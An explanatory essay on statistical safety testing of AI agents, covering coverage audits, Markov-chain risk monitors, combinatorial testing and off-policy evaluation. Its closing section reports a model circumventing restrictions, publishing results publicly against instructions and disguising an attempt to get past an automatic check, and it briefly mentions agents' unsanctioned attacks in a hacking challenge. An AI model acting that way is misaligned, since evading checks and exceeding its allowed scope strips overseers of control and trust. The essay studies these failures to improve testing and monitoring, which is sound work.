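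To decide whether a benchmark already covered a new case, the researchers had a model write a safety rule for each of the benchmark's own cases and reduced the rules to a small set. They then added the rules one at a time to the agent's instructions and ran the new cases again. A case counted as uncovered if the agent still behaved unsafely with all the rules added. Under this definition, two cases are of the same kind if one rule prevents both, so nobody has to judge whether the failures look similar.

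They report that existing benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe interaction patterns uncovered. But the percentages they measured are shares of their own 500 generated cases, not of all the unsafe situations an agent could meet, and ranged from 5.6% to 78% depending on the environment and the agent's model. In the health environment of one benchmark, the rate was 69.6% for an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini and 13.4% for one that ran on GPT-5. The GPT-4o-mini rate was 20.2% when a model wrote the test cases directly, without first listing sequences of tool calls. The benchmark was the same in all three measurements, so the rate also reflects how good the case generator is at causing trouble and how well the agent applies the rules to new situations.

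The audit is good evidence that the benchmarks have gaps, because each uncovered case is an example of one. It can't measure how large the gaps are, because that would require a complete list of unsafe situations, which Chen and colleagues accept is impossible.

### A Markov chain of abstract states

To estimate a failure rate, a tester needs to know how often the agent moves from one state to another and how often those moves end in failure. Counting states doesn't provide this, even with a good list of them. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates these probabilities from recorded runs and uses them to warn of a failure before it happens.

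One of their examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An expert writes down the unsafe condition, and the method extracts a few yes-or-no questions, called predicates, from it. Here the predicates are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for at least ten minutes. The answers define the abstract state. Three predicates allow at most eight states, and the researchers remove impossible ones, such as being in the kitchen and away from it at the same time.

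They then run the agent, translate each run into a sequence of abstract states, and count the moves between them. In their example, the agent left the state "stove off, in the kitchen" 184 times, and 31 of those moves led to "stove on, in the kitchen", which gives a probability of 16.85%. The resulting table of probabilities is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

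Some possible moves may not occur in the recorded runs, and the researchers don't want to give them a probability of zero. They use

P(next state j | state i) = (nᵢⱼ + α) / (nᵢ + kᵢα)

where nᵢⱼ counts the moves from i to j, nᵢ counts all the moves from i, kᵢ is the number of moves from i that are physically possible, and α is 1. This correction has a large effect on small samples. If a state has 30 recorded moves and three possible next states, a move that never happened gets a probability of 1/33, or about 3%.

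The last step calculates the risk from each state. Write u(s) for the probability that the agent eventually reaches the unsafe state from state s. It equals 1 for the unsafe state itself and 0 for any state from which the agent can't reach it. For every other state it is the average over the possible next states:

u(s) = sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s) × u(s′)

Standard software solves these equations. While the agent works, a monitor looks up the current abstract state and intervenes if the probability of staying safe, 1 − u(s), falls below a chosen threshold. It can stop the agent or add a warning to its instructions.

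Combining information from every step of every run does not improve the chain's estimate of how often whole runs fail. If every recorded run ends either safely or in the unsafe state, a chain without the correction gives exactly the share of recorded runs that failed. Every recorded move into a state is matched by a move out of it until the run ends, so the chain sends the same proportion of runs to each ending as in the recorded runs. If no recorded run failed, the uncorrected chain gives a failure rate of zero, and a higher figure can come only from the correction.

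Wang and colleagues calculate how many runs they would need to estimate the chain's probabilities to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. Simulated driving would need between 185 and 1,016 runs without the correction. Hoeffding's bound also requires 185 runs, without using a chain. The household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs with the correction. The team deliberately used only 30 runs per task, to test whether the warnings are useful rather than to certify the probabilities.

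With so few runs, the warnings can be unreliable. In simulated driving, where the system was not a language model, a 30% threshold raised no false alarms, but a 50% threshold raised false alarms in 75% of scenarios where nothing went wrong. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the strictness of the threshold and partly to errors in the chain.

### When two histories share a state

The chain is useful for estimating risk partway through a run, and this is where it needs an additional assumption. The probability of each next state must depend only on the current abstract state, and not on how the agent got there. Kemeny and Snell described the condition in *Finite Markov Chains* (1960) and called it lumpability. Suppose that a tester groups detailed states into abstract states A, B and so on. The grouping is lumpable if, for any two detailed states s and s′ in the same group A and for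 every group B,

P(next state is in B | s) = P(next state is in B | s′)

A tester can drop details from an agent's state without changing any prediction if those details don't affect what the agent does next. Predictions from the full state don't need this assumption, because the full state includes the agent's whole history. But the tester has to group states to make them recur, and each detail dropped may affect the agent's next action.

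Suppose the maintenance agent's tester uses the abstract state "about to delete a folder that matches the ticket". If the agent listed the folder's contents before reaching this state, it makes an unauthorised deletion 1% of the time. If it didn't look inside, the rate is 20%. The grouping isn't lumpable, because the risk depends on what the agent did before it reached the state.

In 1,000 test visits to this state, the agent listed the contents first in 900 and didn't in 100. It failed 9 times after listing (1%) and 20 times without listing (20%), so the measured failure rate is 2.9%. Later, administrators begin to write the exact folder name in their tickets, and the agent starts to skip the listing half the time. The failure rate becomes 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%, more than three times as high, although the agent behaves as before after each history.

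A larger test wouldn't have helped, because a million visits in the original proportions would still give an estimate of 2.9%, with a very narrow confidence interval that excludes 10.5%. Wang and colleagues warn that the Markov assumption can fail in this way, and that their guarantee about the number of runs doesn't cover errors from a poorly chosen abstraction.

The chain can also be wrong when the proportions haven't changed. A monitor that intervenes when the probability of staying safe is below 90% would get an estimate of 97.1% in this state and allow every deletion. But the true probability is 80% when the agent hasn't looked inside the folder, so the monitor should intervene in that case. Adding an earlier abstract state for "listing a folder" doesn't solve the problem, because once the agent reaches the shared state, the chain has no record of the previous state and gives the same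 97.1% whether or not the agent listed the folder.

Testers can check for this problem by splitting the visits to an abstract state according to something in the history and comparing what happened next. About 40 visits from each history give them an 80% chance of telling a rate of 1% from a rate of 20% at the usual 5% significance level. Telling 0.1% from 1% takes about 1,050 visits from each. But testers can compare only the histories they thought to separate.

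If the check finds a difference, the tester can add another predicate. A predicate for whether the agent has listed the folder's contents would split the state into two, with failure rates of 1% and 20%. But each new predicate can double the number of states. Ten predicates allow up to 1,024 states and 20 allow more than a million, and each state needs enough visits to measure its failure rate. With enough predicates, state explosion returns and almost every state a run visits is new again.

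An abstract state can thus serve as a unit of coverage, but only if it is coarse enough to recur and fine enough to be lumpable. For a narrow failure, such as leaving the stove on, an expert may be able to capture everything relevant in three or four questions. This is much harder for an agent that reads free text, because one sentence in an administrator's reply can change what the agent does 20 steps later.

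### Fewer reachable states

A developer can prevent the agent from reaching most states instead of trying to cover them all. If the maintenance agent's account on the server has no permission to delete anything outside the web server's log folder, no sequence of actions can delete data elsewhere, and nobody has to test for it. The restriction has to apply to the account, because removing a "delete" tool isn't enough if the agent can still run a script that deletes files.

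A developer can also fix the order of the work. Suppose the agent must always measure the disk, list old logs, check their dates, move them to a holding folder, ask for approval and then empty the folder. If each of the six stages has two possible outcomes, there are at most 64 paths. Sixty runs of a path without a failure put an upper bound of about 5% on its failure rate. Doing this for every path takes 3,840 runs, which is feasible. Cases within a path will still differ, but far less than cases in 40 steps of open-ended work.

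This is a good solution for routine work, and it fits Richard and colleagues' view that testers can still make claims about missions with fixed bounds. But the agent can do less. If a database backup in another folder has filled the disk, neither the restricted agent nor one that must follow the six stages can fix the problem. Such tickets go back to a person, although handling unusual problems is part of the reason for using an agent instead of a script.

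The household experiment by Wang and colleagues indicates roughly how large this drawback can be. Their monitor stops an agent, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, when it reaches a state that the chain marks as risky.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the agent when the chance of staying safe is below 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stops it below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
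| Stops it below 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stops it below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns it below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented almost all the unsafe runs, but the agent completed only about a sixth as many tasks as before. Warning the agent instead of stopping it preserved most of the completed tasks but left more than five times as many unsafe runs. A more capable agent might lose fewer completed tasks, since it would enter risky states less often and might respond better to warnings. A more accurate abstraction should also help, because the monitor would stop fewer safe runs.

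Restrictions also have to work, and developers can test them with ordinary branch coverage because they are part of the software around the model. The code that enforces policies is among the easier parts of that software to test, because each decision has few outcomes and a test can set them directly. But Xiong and colleagues examined 30 such decisions and found that existing tests had tried every outcome for only half.

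A permission also protects only what the developer can describe in advance. If somebody saved the old invoices inside the log folder, the maintenance agent is allowed to delete them. The company can rule out deletions elsewhere on the server, but it still has to find out how often the agent recognises that something in the log folder isn't a log.

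## Combinations of test conditions as the unit of coverage

How often the agent recognises that something in the log folder isn't a log may depend on the wording of the ticket, whether its commands fail, and how rushed the user is. The company can choose the conditions under which the agent works, though it can't list every state the agent will reach. In combinatorial testing, a tester lists those conditions, gives each a few values, and picks tests that together include every combination of values for any two conditions, or any three.

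Combinations matter because a system may work under each condition separately but fail when two occur together. In an example from Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (2012), a medical device failed when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its total flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. A tester who tried every altitude at a normal flow, and every flow at a normal altitude, would have missed the fault.

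### Covering arrays

If the company varies four conditions with three values each, there are 3⁴ = 81 full combinations, but nine tests are enough to include every pair of values from two different conditions.

| Test | Agent's access | Tool errors | User's manner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Log folder | None | Patient | None |
| 2 | Log folder | One | Curt | Tonight |
| 3 | Log folder | Many | Angry | One hour |
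| 4 | Web server's files | None | Curt | One hour |
| 5 | Web server's files | One | Angry | None |
| 6 | Web server's files | Many | Patient | Tonight |
| 7 | Whole server | None | Angry | Tonight |
| 8 | Whole server | One | Patient | One hour |
| 9 | Whole server | Many | Curt | None |

Any two of the four condition columns contain all nine possible pairs of values. Mathematicians call such a table a covering array. A covering array of strength t has a column for each of k conditions, each with v possible values, and any t columns contain all vᵗ combinations of values at least once. The array above has strength 2. It includes only 36 of the 108 possible triples. For example, the company would never test the agent with access to the whole server, many tool errors and an angry user at once.

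The company's list might also include the ticket's wording, how full the disk is, the number of files in the log folder, the state of the backup, how quickly the administrator replies, and whether anybody else is changing files. Ten conditions with three values each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 full combinations, but only 405 pairs of values. Each test includes 45 of those pairs, so nine tests would be enough if no pair were repeated. With ten conditions some repetition is unavoidable, and *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) gives 14 tests as the proven minimum.

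Covering larger combinations takes more tests. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010) constructed an array of 45 tests that covers all triples of 12 three-valued conditions, and one of 183 tests that covers all combinations of four among 11 such conditions (*Covering and radius-covering arrays*). With ten conditions, the company can delete the spare columns, so it needs at most 45 tests for triples and 183 for combinations of four.

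Adding conditions, by contrast, costs very little. According to Kokkala and colleagues, 15 tests are enough for anything from 11 to 20 three-valued conditions. This is because a test with more conditions also includes more pairs. If the tester chooses values at random, each test includes exactly one ninth of all possible pairs, whether there are ten conditions or a thousand. After N tests, the expected number of missing pairs is

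(number of pairs of values) × (8/9)ᴺ

Once the average number of missed pairs falls below 1, at least one set of N tests must miss none, since no set can miss a fraction of a pair. The average falls below 1 at 51 tests for ten conditions, 91 for 100 and 131 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in conditions adds about 40 tests, because the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of conditions. A carefully designed array needs far fewer, such as the 14 tests for ten conditions.

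An array of strength t, with v values for each condition, needs at least vᵗ tests, so adding values or raising the strength increases this minimum quickly. The mathematician Charles Colbourn gives an array of 13 tests that covers every combination of values for any three of ten conditions when each condition has two values. The company can therefore save many tests by using two values wherever a third adds little.

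Some combinations are impossible. For example, an administrator who never replies can't reply angrily. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives a small example in which constraints like this rule out 2 of 36 combinations. Free tools build arrays that leave out impossible combinations, and Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2016), in *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability*, describe a free tool that measures how many combinations an existing test suite covers. The company could use it on the tickets it already tests.

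### How many conditions a failure needs

Covering all pairs is a good strategy only if most failures need no more than two conditions. Kuhn and Reilly (2002), researchers at NIST, the US government's standards institute, checked this in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*. They read 194 reports of critical bugs in the Mozilla web browser and 171 reports of bugs in the Apache web server. Where a report was clear enough, they counted the conditions needed to reproduce the bug.

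| Conditions | Share of browser bugs that need no more | Share of server bugs that need no more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6% | 41.7% |
| 2 | 76.1% | 70.3% |
| 3 | 95.0% | 89.3% |
| 4 | 97.2% | 96.4% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 96.4% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) added 329 error reports from a large NASA system for managing scientific data, and again no failure needed more than six conditions to trigger it. The paper also summarises a review of 342 medical device recalls, of which only 109 had enough detail to analyse. Testing all pairs of conditions would have found 97% of the faults in those 109, and the most complex fault needed four conditions.

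The results were weaker for the system that most resembles an agent, a program on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft that planned operations without human intervention. Tests covering all pairs of conditions found more than 80% of the bugs that kept it from reaching a correct plan, but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

NIST calls the general pattern the interaction rule. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes tests of all combinations of four to six conditions as "effectively exhaustive", "within reason". In thousands of reports, NIST's researchers have found no failure that needed more than six conditions, according to *Our Research Program*. An earlier NIST page, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, called the evidence "certainly not conclusive".

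Bug reports record only the failures that people encountered, which is a reason for caution. Suppose each condition independently takes one of three equally likely values. A failure that needs two particular values then occurs in one use in nine, while a failure that needs seven occurs in one use in 2,187. Bug reports will therefore contain few seven-value failures even if programs are full of them. Kuhn and Reilly acknowledge that people may have found the easier bugs. They also suspect that some server reports overstate the number of conditions involved, because they list settings that may have had nothing to do with the bug. The missing failures matter most to a company that worries about a single catastrophic deletion.

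### Applying the rule to agents

The NIST studies examined ordinary programs, where a combination of conditions usually either triggers a fault or doesn't. With an agent, a condition changes the probability of failure. Suppose the maintenance agent makes unauthorised deletions at these invented rates:

| | All commands work | Listing a folder fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ticket | 1% | 2% |
| Vague ticket | 3% | 20% |

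The agent fails 1% of the time when neither condition is present. A vague ticket alone adds two points and a failed listing alone adds one, so a tester who changed one condition at a time would expect a 4% failure rate with both. The actual rate is 20%, and the extra 16 points are the interaction between the two conditions. It's unclear how many conditions this failure needs, and strictly speaking it needs none, because the agent sometimes fails without either. To test the interaction rule on agents, researchers would have to count the conditions that raise the failure rate substantially, and the count would depend on what they meant by "substantially", which the NIST percentages can't settle.

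The unsanctioned attacks in AISI's hacking challenge illustrate the difficulty. Internet access was clearly necessary for them, but the error in the prompt wasn't, since some agents misbehaved without it. It is unknown whether the disabled classifiers or the lack of an instruction to stay off the open internet contributed, because both conditions were present throughout the test.

A bigger problem is that the tester's list may leave out a relevant condition. Kuhn and Reilly write that combinatorial testing gives high assurance only if testers can work out the relevant conditions from the system's specification. They doubted this was possible even for the browser, where almost every bug report involved a condition that appeared in no other report. The company's ten conditions don't include whether the log folder contains anything besides logs. If every test uses a folder containing only logs,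 14 tests can cover all the listed pairs and still cannot reveal that the agent deletes invoices.

Each value also stands for many cases. Kuhn and colleagues explain that testers group values into classes and assume that if the software handles one member correctly, it will handle the others too. This assumption is reasonable for a number in a form, but "a vague ticket" could be any of thousands of sentences, and an agent may respond differently to each. A tutorial by SBA Research (2019), an Austrian security research centre, lists the choice of classes and timing problems among the issues that the interaction rule doesn't solve.

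Some researchers have extended combinatorial testing to neural networks. *DeepCT*, a method covered in the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), searches for inputs that produce untested combinations of neuron activity, which takes a lot of computation for large models. Another method uses a covering array to choose which objects to place together in a test image. The second method carries over more easily to agents. A tester who assembles the server from known files also knows which ones the agent may delete, which makes grading easier.

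Among the coverage measures for agents, Bhardwaj's come close to this approach, but they score tools, models and extreme parameter values separately. A test suite can try every tool and every model without trying every tool with every model, and a measure of pair coverage would show which pairs were missed. Bhardwaj notes that an agent may work with one model and fail with another because the models have different conventions for calling tools, which is an interaction between model and tool.

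### Conditions that arise during a run

A tester can't set every condition before a run starts. The company can arrange for the agent's third listing command to fail, but if the agent finishes its work after two, the run never includes the error. Richard and colleagues point out that established test methods expect testers to specify the inputs in advance, whereas an agent determines part of its own input by choosing what to read. A combination should therefore count as covered only if the agent encountered it. If the agent independently encounters each of two such conditions in half of its runs, it encounters both in a quarter of them. The tester then needs 11 runs for a 95% chance of including the pair at least once.

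The condition under test may also affect what the agent reads. If the agent opens fewer folders when the user is angry, a higher failure rate in those runs might come from the unopened folders instead of directly from the user's tone. Richard and colleagues argue that this makes it harder to attribute a difference to the condition that the tester set. If the tester assigns conditions to runs at random, the comparison still measures the total effect of an angry user, but it doesn't explain how the effect arises.

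The order of events can also matter. A listing error before the agent has seen the invoices is a different situation from the same error afterwards. Kuhn and colleagues warned that combinatorial testing may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, and agents depend heavily on such sequences. A tester can add "error before or after the folder is opened" as another condition, but ten events can occur in more than 3.6 million orders, so someone has to decide which orders are worth testing.

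### Repeating each combination

Because an agent's runs vary, one run of each combination isn't enough. If the agent fails in 20% of runs under a combination, it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it fails in 5%, it takes 59. For the company's ten conditions, this gives the following totals:

| Combinations covered | Tests | Runs to catch a 20% failure rate | Runs to catch a 5% failure rate |
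|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 14 | 196 | 826 |
| All triples | 45 | 630 | 2,655 |
| All combinations of four | 183 | 2,562 | 10,797 |
| All ten conditions | 59,049 | 826,686 | about 3.5 million |

Covering pairs and triples still takes a manageable number of runs. The company can also cover more combinations with the 196 runs by randomly swapping the values within each column before each repetition, for example by exchanging "angry" with "patient" throughout. Every pair still gets at least 14 runs, and the runs together include almost all the triples.

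Testing at higher strengths, which NIST recommends for strong assurance, takes much more running time for agents than for ordinary programs. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues describe a trial on avionics software in which testers ran and analysed 47,040 tests in 2.6 hours and found every planted defect. If an agent took ten minutes per run, that many runs would take 7,840 hours, although many could run in parallel.

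### Factorial designs

A covering array is good for finding failures but poor for identifying their causes. When a test with ten conditions fails, the cause could be any of the 45 pairs of conditions, a larger combination, or chance. To measure how much each condition contributes, experimenters use a factorial design, which runs every combination of a few conditions several times. The invented table of vague tickets and failed listings shows a factorial design with four combinations. With 200 runs of each combination, the company could estimate the 16-point interaction to within about 6.5 points. Every run contributes to the estimates for both conditions, so the design needs fewer runs than separate experiments on each condition.

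Bjarnason and colleagues tested twelve configurations in a factorial design, and their results show an interaction between model and temperature. Lowering the temperature to 0 hurt DeepSWE-preview but hardly affected Devstral-2. A tester who had tried both temperatures only on Devstral-2 would have concluded that temperature didn't matter.

Neither design directly gives the failure rate in real use. As with kinds of ticket, the company would have to weight each combination's failure rate by how often that combination occurs.

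With ten conditions, the company can't measure all 59,049 failure rates. It could assume that only single conditions and pairs affect the failure rate, which is a version of the interaction rule. Even then, a standard statistical model has 201 unknown quantities (one baseline, 20 for single conditions and 180 for pairs), so the company would need to test at least 201 combinations to estimate them. The 14 tests that cover all pairs aren't enough to separate even the effects of the single conditions. An approach that needs fewer runs is to use the covering array to find failures, then run a full factorial design on the three or four conditions that seem to cause them. Four conditions with three values each have 81 combinations, and running each one 60 times would take 4,860 runs.

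## Using old trajectories to predict a changed agent or environment

Suppose the company now has 10,000 recorded runs of its maintenance agent. Then the provider releases a new model, or the company adds a tool for resizing disks or raises the step limit from 40 to 100. Running every test again takes time, and the company can't repeat the runs that came from real work, because administrators answered the agent's questions on live servers. It would rather predict the new agent's failure rate from the runs it already has.

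Predicting behaviour from old runs is harder for an agent than for a program that sorts photographs. A new version of the program receives the same photographs as the old one, but an agent's actions help determine what it sees next. If the new model opens folders more often, it finds the invoices more often, and its later steps take place in situations that are rare in the old runs. The resizing tool allows actions that no old run contains. If the step limit is raised to 100, the old runs contain no evidence about steps 41 to 100.

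The population of runs can also change when nobody has updated anything. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps memories between sessions isn't the same system from one week to the next. They argue that test evidence about such agents should come with expiry conditions.

### Reweighting old runs

If the model is the only thing that has changed, a tester can try to correct the old sample by giving more weight to the runs that are more typical of the new agent, a method called importance sampling. Using it to judge one policy from the runs of another is called off-policy evaluation, which researchers developed partly for fields such as medicine, where trying out a new policy can be dangerous.

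The weight of a run is its probability under the new policy, π₁, divided by its probability under the old one, π₀. The factors for the task and the environment's results are the same for both agents, so they cancel and leave one ratio per step:

w = π₁(a₁ | h₁)/π₀(a₁ | h₁) × π₁(a₂ | h₂)/π₀(a₂ | h₂) × …

For each recorded run, the tester finds the probability of the recorded action at every step under the old and new models, divides the new probability by the old, and multiplies these ratios together to get a weight, w. The estimated failure rate is the average of w × f over the runs, where f is 1 if the run contained the failure and 0 if it didn't. This estimate is right on average, however different the two agents are, as long as the old agent had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take.

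Suppose the two agents differ only in how often they act without first checking what they are about to change. The old agent does this in 10% of steps and the new one in 20%. The ratio is 0.2/0.1 = 2 for each unchecked action and 0.8/0.9 = 8/9 for each checked action. A 40-step run with four unchecked actions, which is typical of the old agent, gets a weight of 2⁴ × (8/9)³⁶, or about 0.23. A run with twelve unchecked actions gets a weight of about 151.

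The method is difficult to apply to language models. A model's action consists of many tokens, often after long reasoning. If the tester multiplies the probabilities of the tokens, the product has thousands of factors instead of 40. The tester could instead use the probability of the action alone, but that is a sum over every wording that leads to the action, which the tester can only estimate by sampling. The provider may also not reveal the probabilities. If the old agent ran at temperature 0, it had almost no chance of doing anything other than what it did, so its runs can't be used to predict an agent that chooses differently.

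### The curse of horizon

The weights average 1 over the old agent's runs, but they can vary enormously, which makes the estimate imprecise. The usual measure of this variation is ρ, the average squared weight (not the intraclass correlation, which is also written ρ). *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) explains that N old runs give about as precise an estimate as N/ρ new ones.

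In the example, the average squared ratio at one step is 0.1 × 2² + 0.9 × (8/9)², or about 1.11. If it is 1.1 and the ratios at different steps are independent, the averages multiply, so the average squared ratio for a 100-step run is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. The company's 10,000 old runs are then worth about 0.7 of a new run. The table shows how many new runs they are worth for other horizons and changes in the agent. The percentages give one example of a change that produces each average.

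| Steps | Average squared ratio 1.01 (10% becomes 13%) | 1.1 (10% becomes 19.5%) | 1.5 (10% becomes 31%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,053 | 3,855 | 173 |
| 40 | 6,717 | 221 | 0.0009 |
| 100 | 3,697 | 0.7 | practically none |
| 200 | 1,367 | 0.00005 | practically none |

Reweighting therefore works when the change is very small or the run is short. This result doesn't depend much on independence, because ρ is the same product whenever the average squared ratio is 1.1 in every situation, regardless of what happened before.

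*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) named this problem the curse of horizon. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proved under mild assumptions that the variance of the estimate grows at least exponentially with the number of steps once runs are long enough. It also showed that the weight of a typical run shrinks towards zero as runs get longer. The estimate is right on average only because a few runs have huge weights, and the sample may include none of them.

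This can happen with the agents that differ in their unchecked actions. Over 100 steps, a typical old run has ten unchecked actions and a weight of about 0.03. About 19% of the new agent's runs would have 24 or more unchecked actions, but only one old run in 25,000 does, so a sample of 10,000 old runs will probably contain none. If the invoices are most at risk in those runs, the estimate will usually be far too low.

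Testers can't rely on the weights to reveal the problem. They usually estimate the effective sample size from the weights, with a formula that never gives less than 1. If the sample contains none of the runs that would have large weights, the weights look too even and the estimate is too high.

The figure of 0.7 is also pessimistic because a few extreme weights dominate an average of squares. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) derives a different threshold for the number of old runs, the geometric mean of the weight over the new agent's runs. ρ is the ordinary mean of the weight over the same runs. The geometric mean is never larger, and *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that there is no limit to how far apart the two can be. For the agents in the example, ρ is about 37,600 at 100 steps and the geometric mean is about 85.

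In this example 85 old runs would be far too few, since even 10,000 miss a fifth of the new agent's behaviour. But some estimates from 10,000 runs could be more useful than you would expect from the figure of 0.7, especially for failures that don't depend on the rare runs. The lower threshold also grows exponentially, and is about 7,200 at 200 steps.

### When testers can avoid the curse

A tester can weight each event by only the ratios up to the step where it happened, since later actions can't have caused it. If the agent's unauthorised deletions happen by step 10, each weight contains at most ten ratios. With an average squared ratio of 1.1, the 10,000 old runs would be worth nearly 4,000 new ones, even if the runs continued for 100 steps. This doesn't help with failures near the end of a run.

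Liu, Bacon and Brunskill found that these step-by-step weights can reduce the growth in variance from exponential to quadratic in the horizon, but only if whatever the tester is counting becomes rare quickly enough at later steps. They also give a two-step example in which step-by-step weights increase the variance, from 0.23 with whole-run weights to 0.27.

A more ambitious approach weights states instead of trajectories. Liu, Tang and colleagues illustrate it with states arranged in a ring. One policy usually moves clockwise and the other anticlockwise, so their trajectories are very different, but both visit every state equally often. The tester can weight each step by the ratio of the new policy's probability of taking that action to the old policy's, and the length of the run no longer affects the weight. In general, the weight is that ratio multiplied by how often the new policy visits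 the state relative to the old one.

This approach requires that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and that the old runs include every state the new policy visits. The tester must also use the recorded moves between states to estimate how often the new policy would visit each one. If the ratios between these visit frequencies and those of the old policy are known and bounded, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill prove that the variance grows no faster than the square of the horizon.

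The approach also requires states to recur, which an agent's full states don't. *From Importance Sampling to Doubly Robust Policy Gradient* (2019) calls such a problem tree-structured, meaning that only one trajectory leads to each state. Weighting states is then the same as weighting trajectories, so the tester gains nothing. Abstract states do recur, but to use them the tester has to assume that the grouping of full states into abstract ones is lumpable.

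In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Li (2015) derive a minimum variance for any unbiased estimate in the tree-structured case, where the tester assumes almost nothing. Knowing more about the problem's structure lowers this minimum, but they argue that every assumption the tester makes reduces the credibility of the result.

Another option is to fit a model of the environment to the old runs and simulate the new policy in it. These estimates are usually steady, but they can have a bias that is hard to measure. Jiang and Li propose an estimator that combines a fitted model with weights. For a single step it is

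estimate = model's prediction + weight × (observed result − model's prediction for that action)

The same correction can be applied at every step of a longer run. If the predictions are good, the weights multiply only small errors, so the estimate varies less. Even if the predictions are bad, the estimate remains unbiased as long as the tester fits the model on different runs. But even perfect predictions of the average outcome don't remove the variation from unpredictable parts of the environment, such as an administrator's replies.

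None of the weighting methods can account for the company's new tool and longer step limit, because no old run contains the new actions or the extra steps. A fitted model's predictions about them would only be guesses. It is usually better to run the new agent. With 100-step runs, even 300 new ones are often better evidence than 10,000 old ones.

### Errors that compound

A tester could avoid long products of ratios by checking the new agent one step at a time. The tester picks situations from the old runs, records the new agent's next action in each, and counts the mistakes. But the new agent will meet different situations in its own runs, partly because of its earlier mistakes.

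Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for programs that learn to copy an expert. They proved that if a program makes mistakes in a share ε of the situations the expert meets, it will make at most T²ε mistakes on average in its own runs of T steps, compared with Tε if its error rate stayed the same. The program's first mistake may come at any of the T steps, with an average chance of about ε at each. That mistake may lead to a situation the expert never met, where the program may get all the remaining steps wrong, up to T of them. With a measured error rate of 0.1%, a program could therefore average as many as 10 mistakes in 100 steps, rather than 0.1.

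*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites Kääriäinen's example of the worst case. A program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. In training it is given the correct previous item, but in use it is given its own prediction, so one error can make the following predictions wrong until another error happens to reverse it. By the paper's formula, a program with a 1% error rate in training would make about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100, instead of one.

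However, the limit is loose in several situations. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) points out that the loss can't exceed T, so the limit is uninformative once ε reaches 1/T, which is 2.5% for a 40-step run. It also attributes the square to a program being unable to recover from a mistake, and many agents can recover. If the maintenance agent mistypes a folder's name, it gets an error message and tries again, which hardly affects the rest of the run. But if it misreads a ticket at step 2, it may work on the wrong folder for the next 38 steps.

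Ross, Gordon and Bagnell prove that if testers measure ε in the situations the program itself reaches, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows with T rather than T². When a mistake ruins the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε.

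How far the old and new agents' results can differ also depends on what the tester counts. The company counts runs that contain an unauthorised deletion, so each run adds at most one failure. Let ε now be the average chance, in the old agent's situations, that the new agent departs from what the old one would have done. The chance that it departs at all during a run of T steps is at most Tε, so the two failure rates differ by at most Tε. With ε at 0.1% and 40 steps, the difference is at most 4 percentage points. That might be acceptable when measuring task success, but it is far too large when deletions should occur in fewer than one in 10,000 runs.

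### Failures that tests had missed

Tests can miss unwanted behaviour when an agent works for longer than the agents they were designed for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work independently for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, added new evaluations and safeguards, and then restored limited access.

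One problem was that this model was more persistent. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one case it spent an hour finding a weakness in its restrictions and then published its results on a public site. It had been told to share them only inside the company, but it followed the project's instructions, which asked for public submission.

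The main cause here was probably that the population had changed. The situations that follow an hour of attempts to get past a restriction hardly existed in the earlier models' runs, so more runs of those models wouldn't have helped. But an internal evaluation of the new model's research ability ran long enough to reveal the behaviour. OpenAI may also have run too few earlier tests of the new model. It doesn't say how many it had run or how often the problem occurred.

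OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. Here the change is in the horizon, the length of the run. If an agent begins to forget its instructions only after 200 steps, no number of 40-step runs will show it. OpenAI reports that training the model to remember instructions kept it within its limits for longer.

In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. After an automatic check blocked its first attempt, the model disguised the next one to get past the check. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. This suggests a weak grader. If a test judges actions one at a time, as many safety controls do, a larger sample only adds more passing results. A grader that read the whole trajectory should have caught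 this case easily, because the model openly described what it was doing. OpenAI doesn't say how its earlier evaluations graded runs, so the weakness may have been only in the safety controls.

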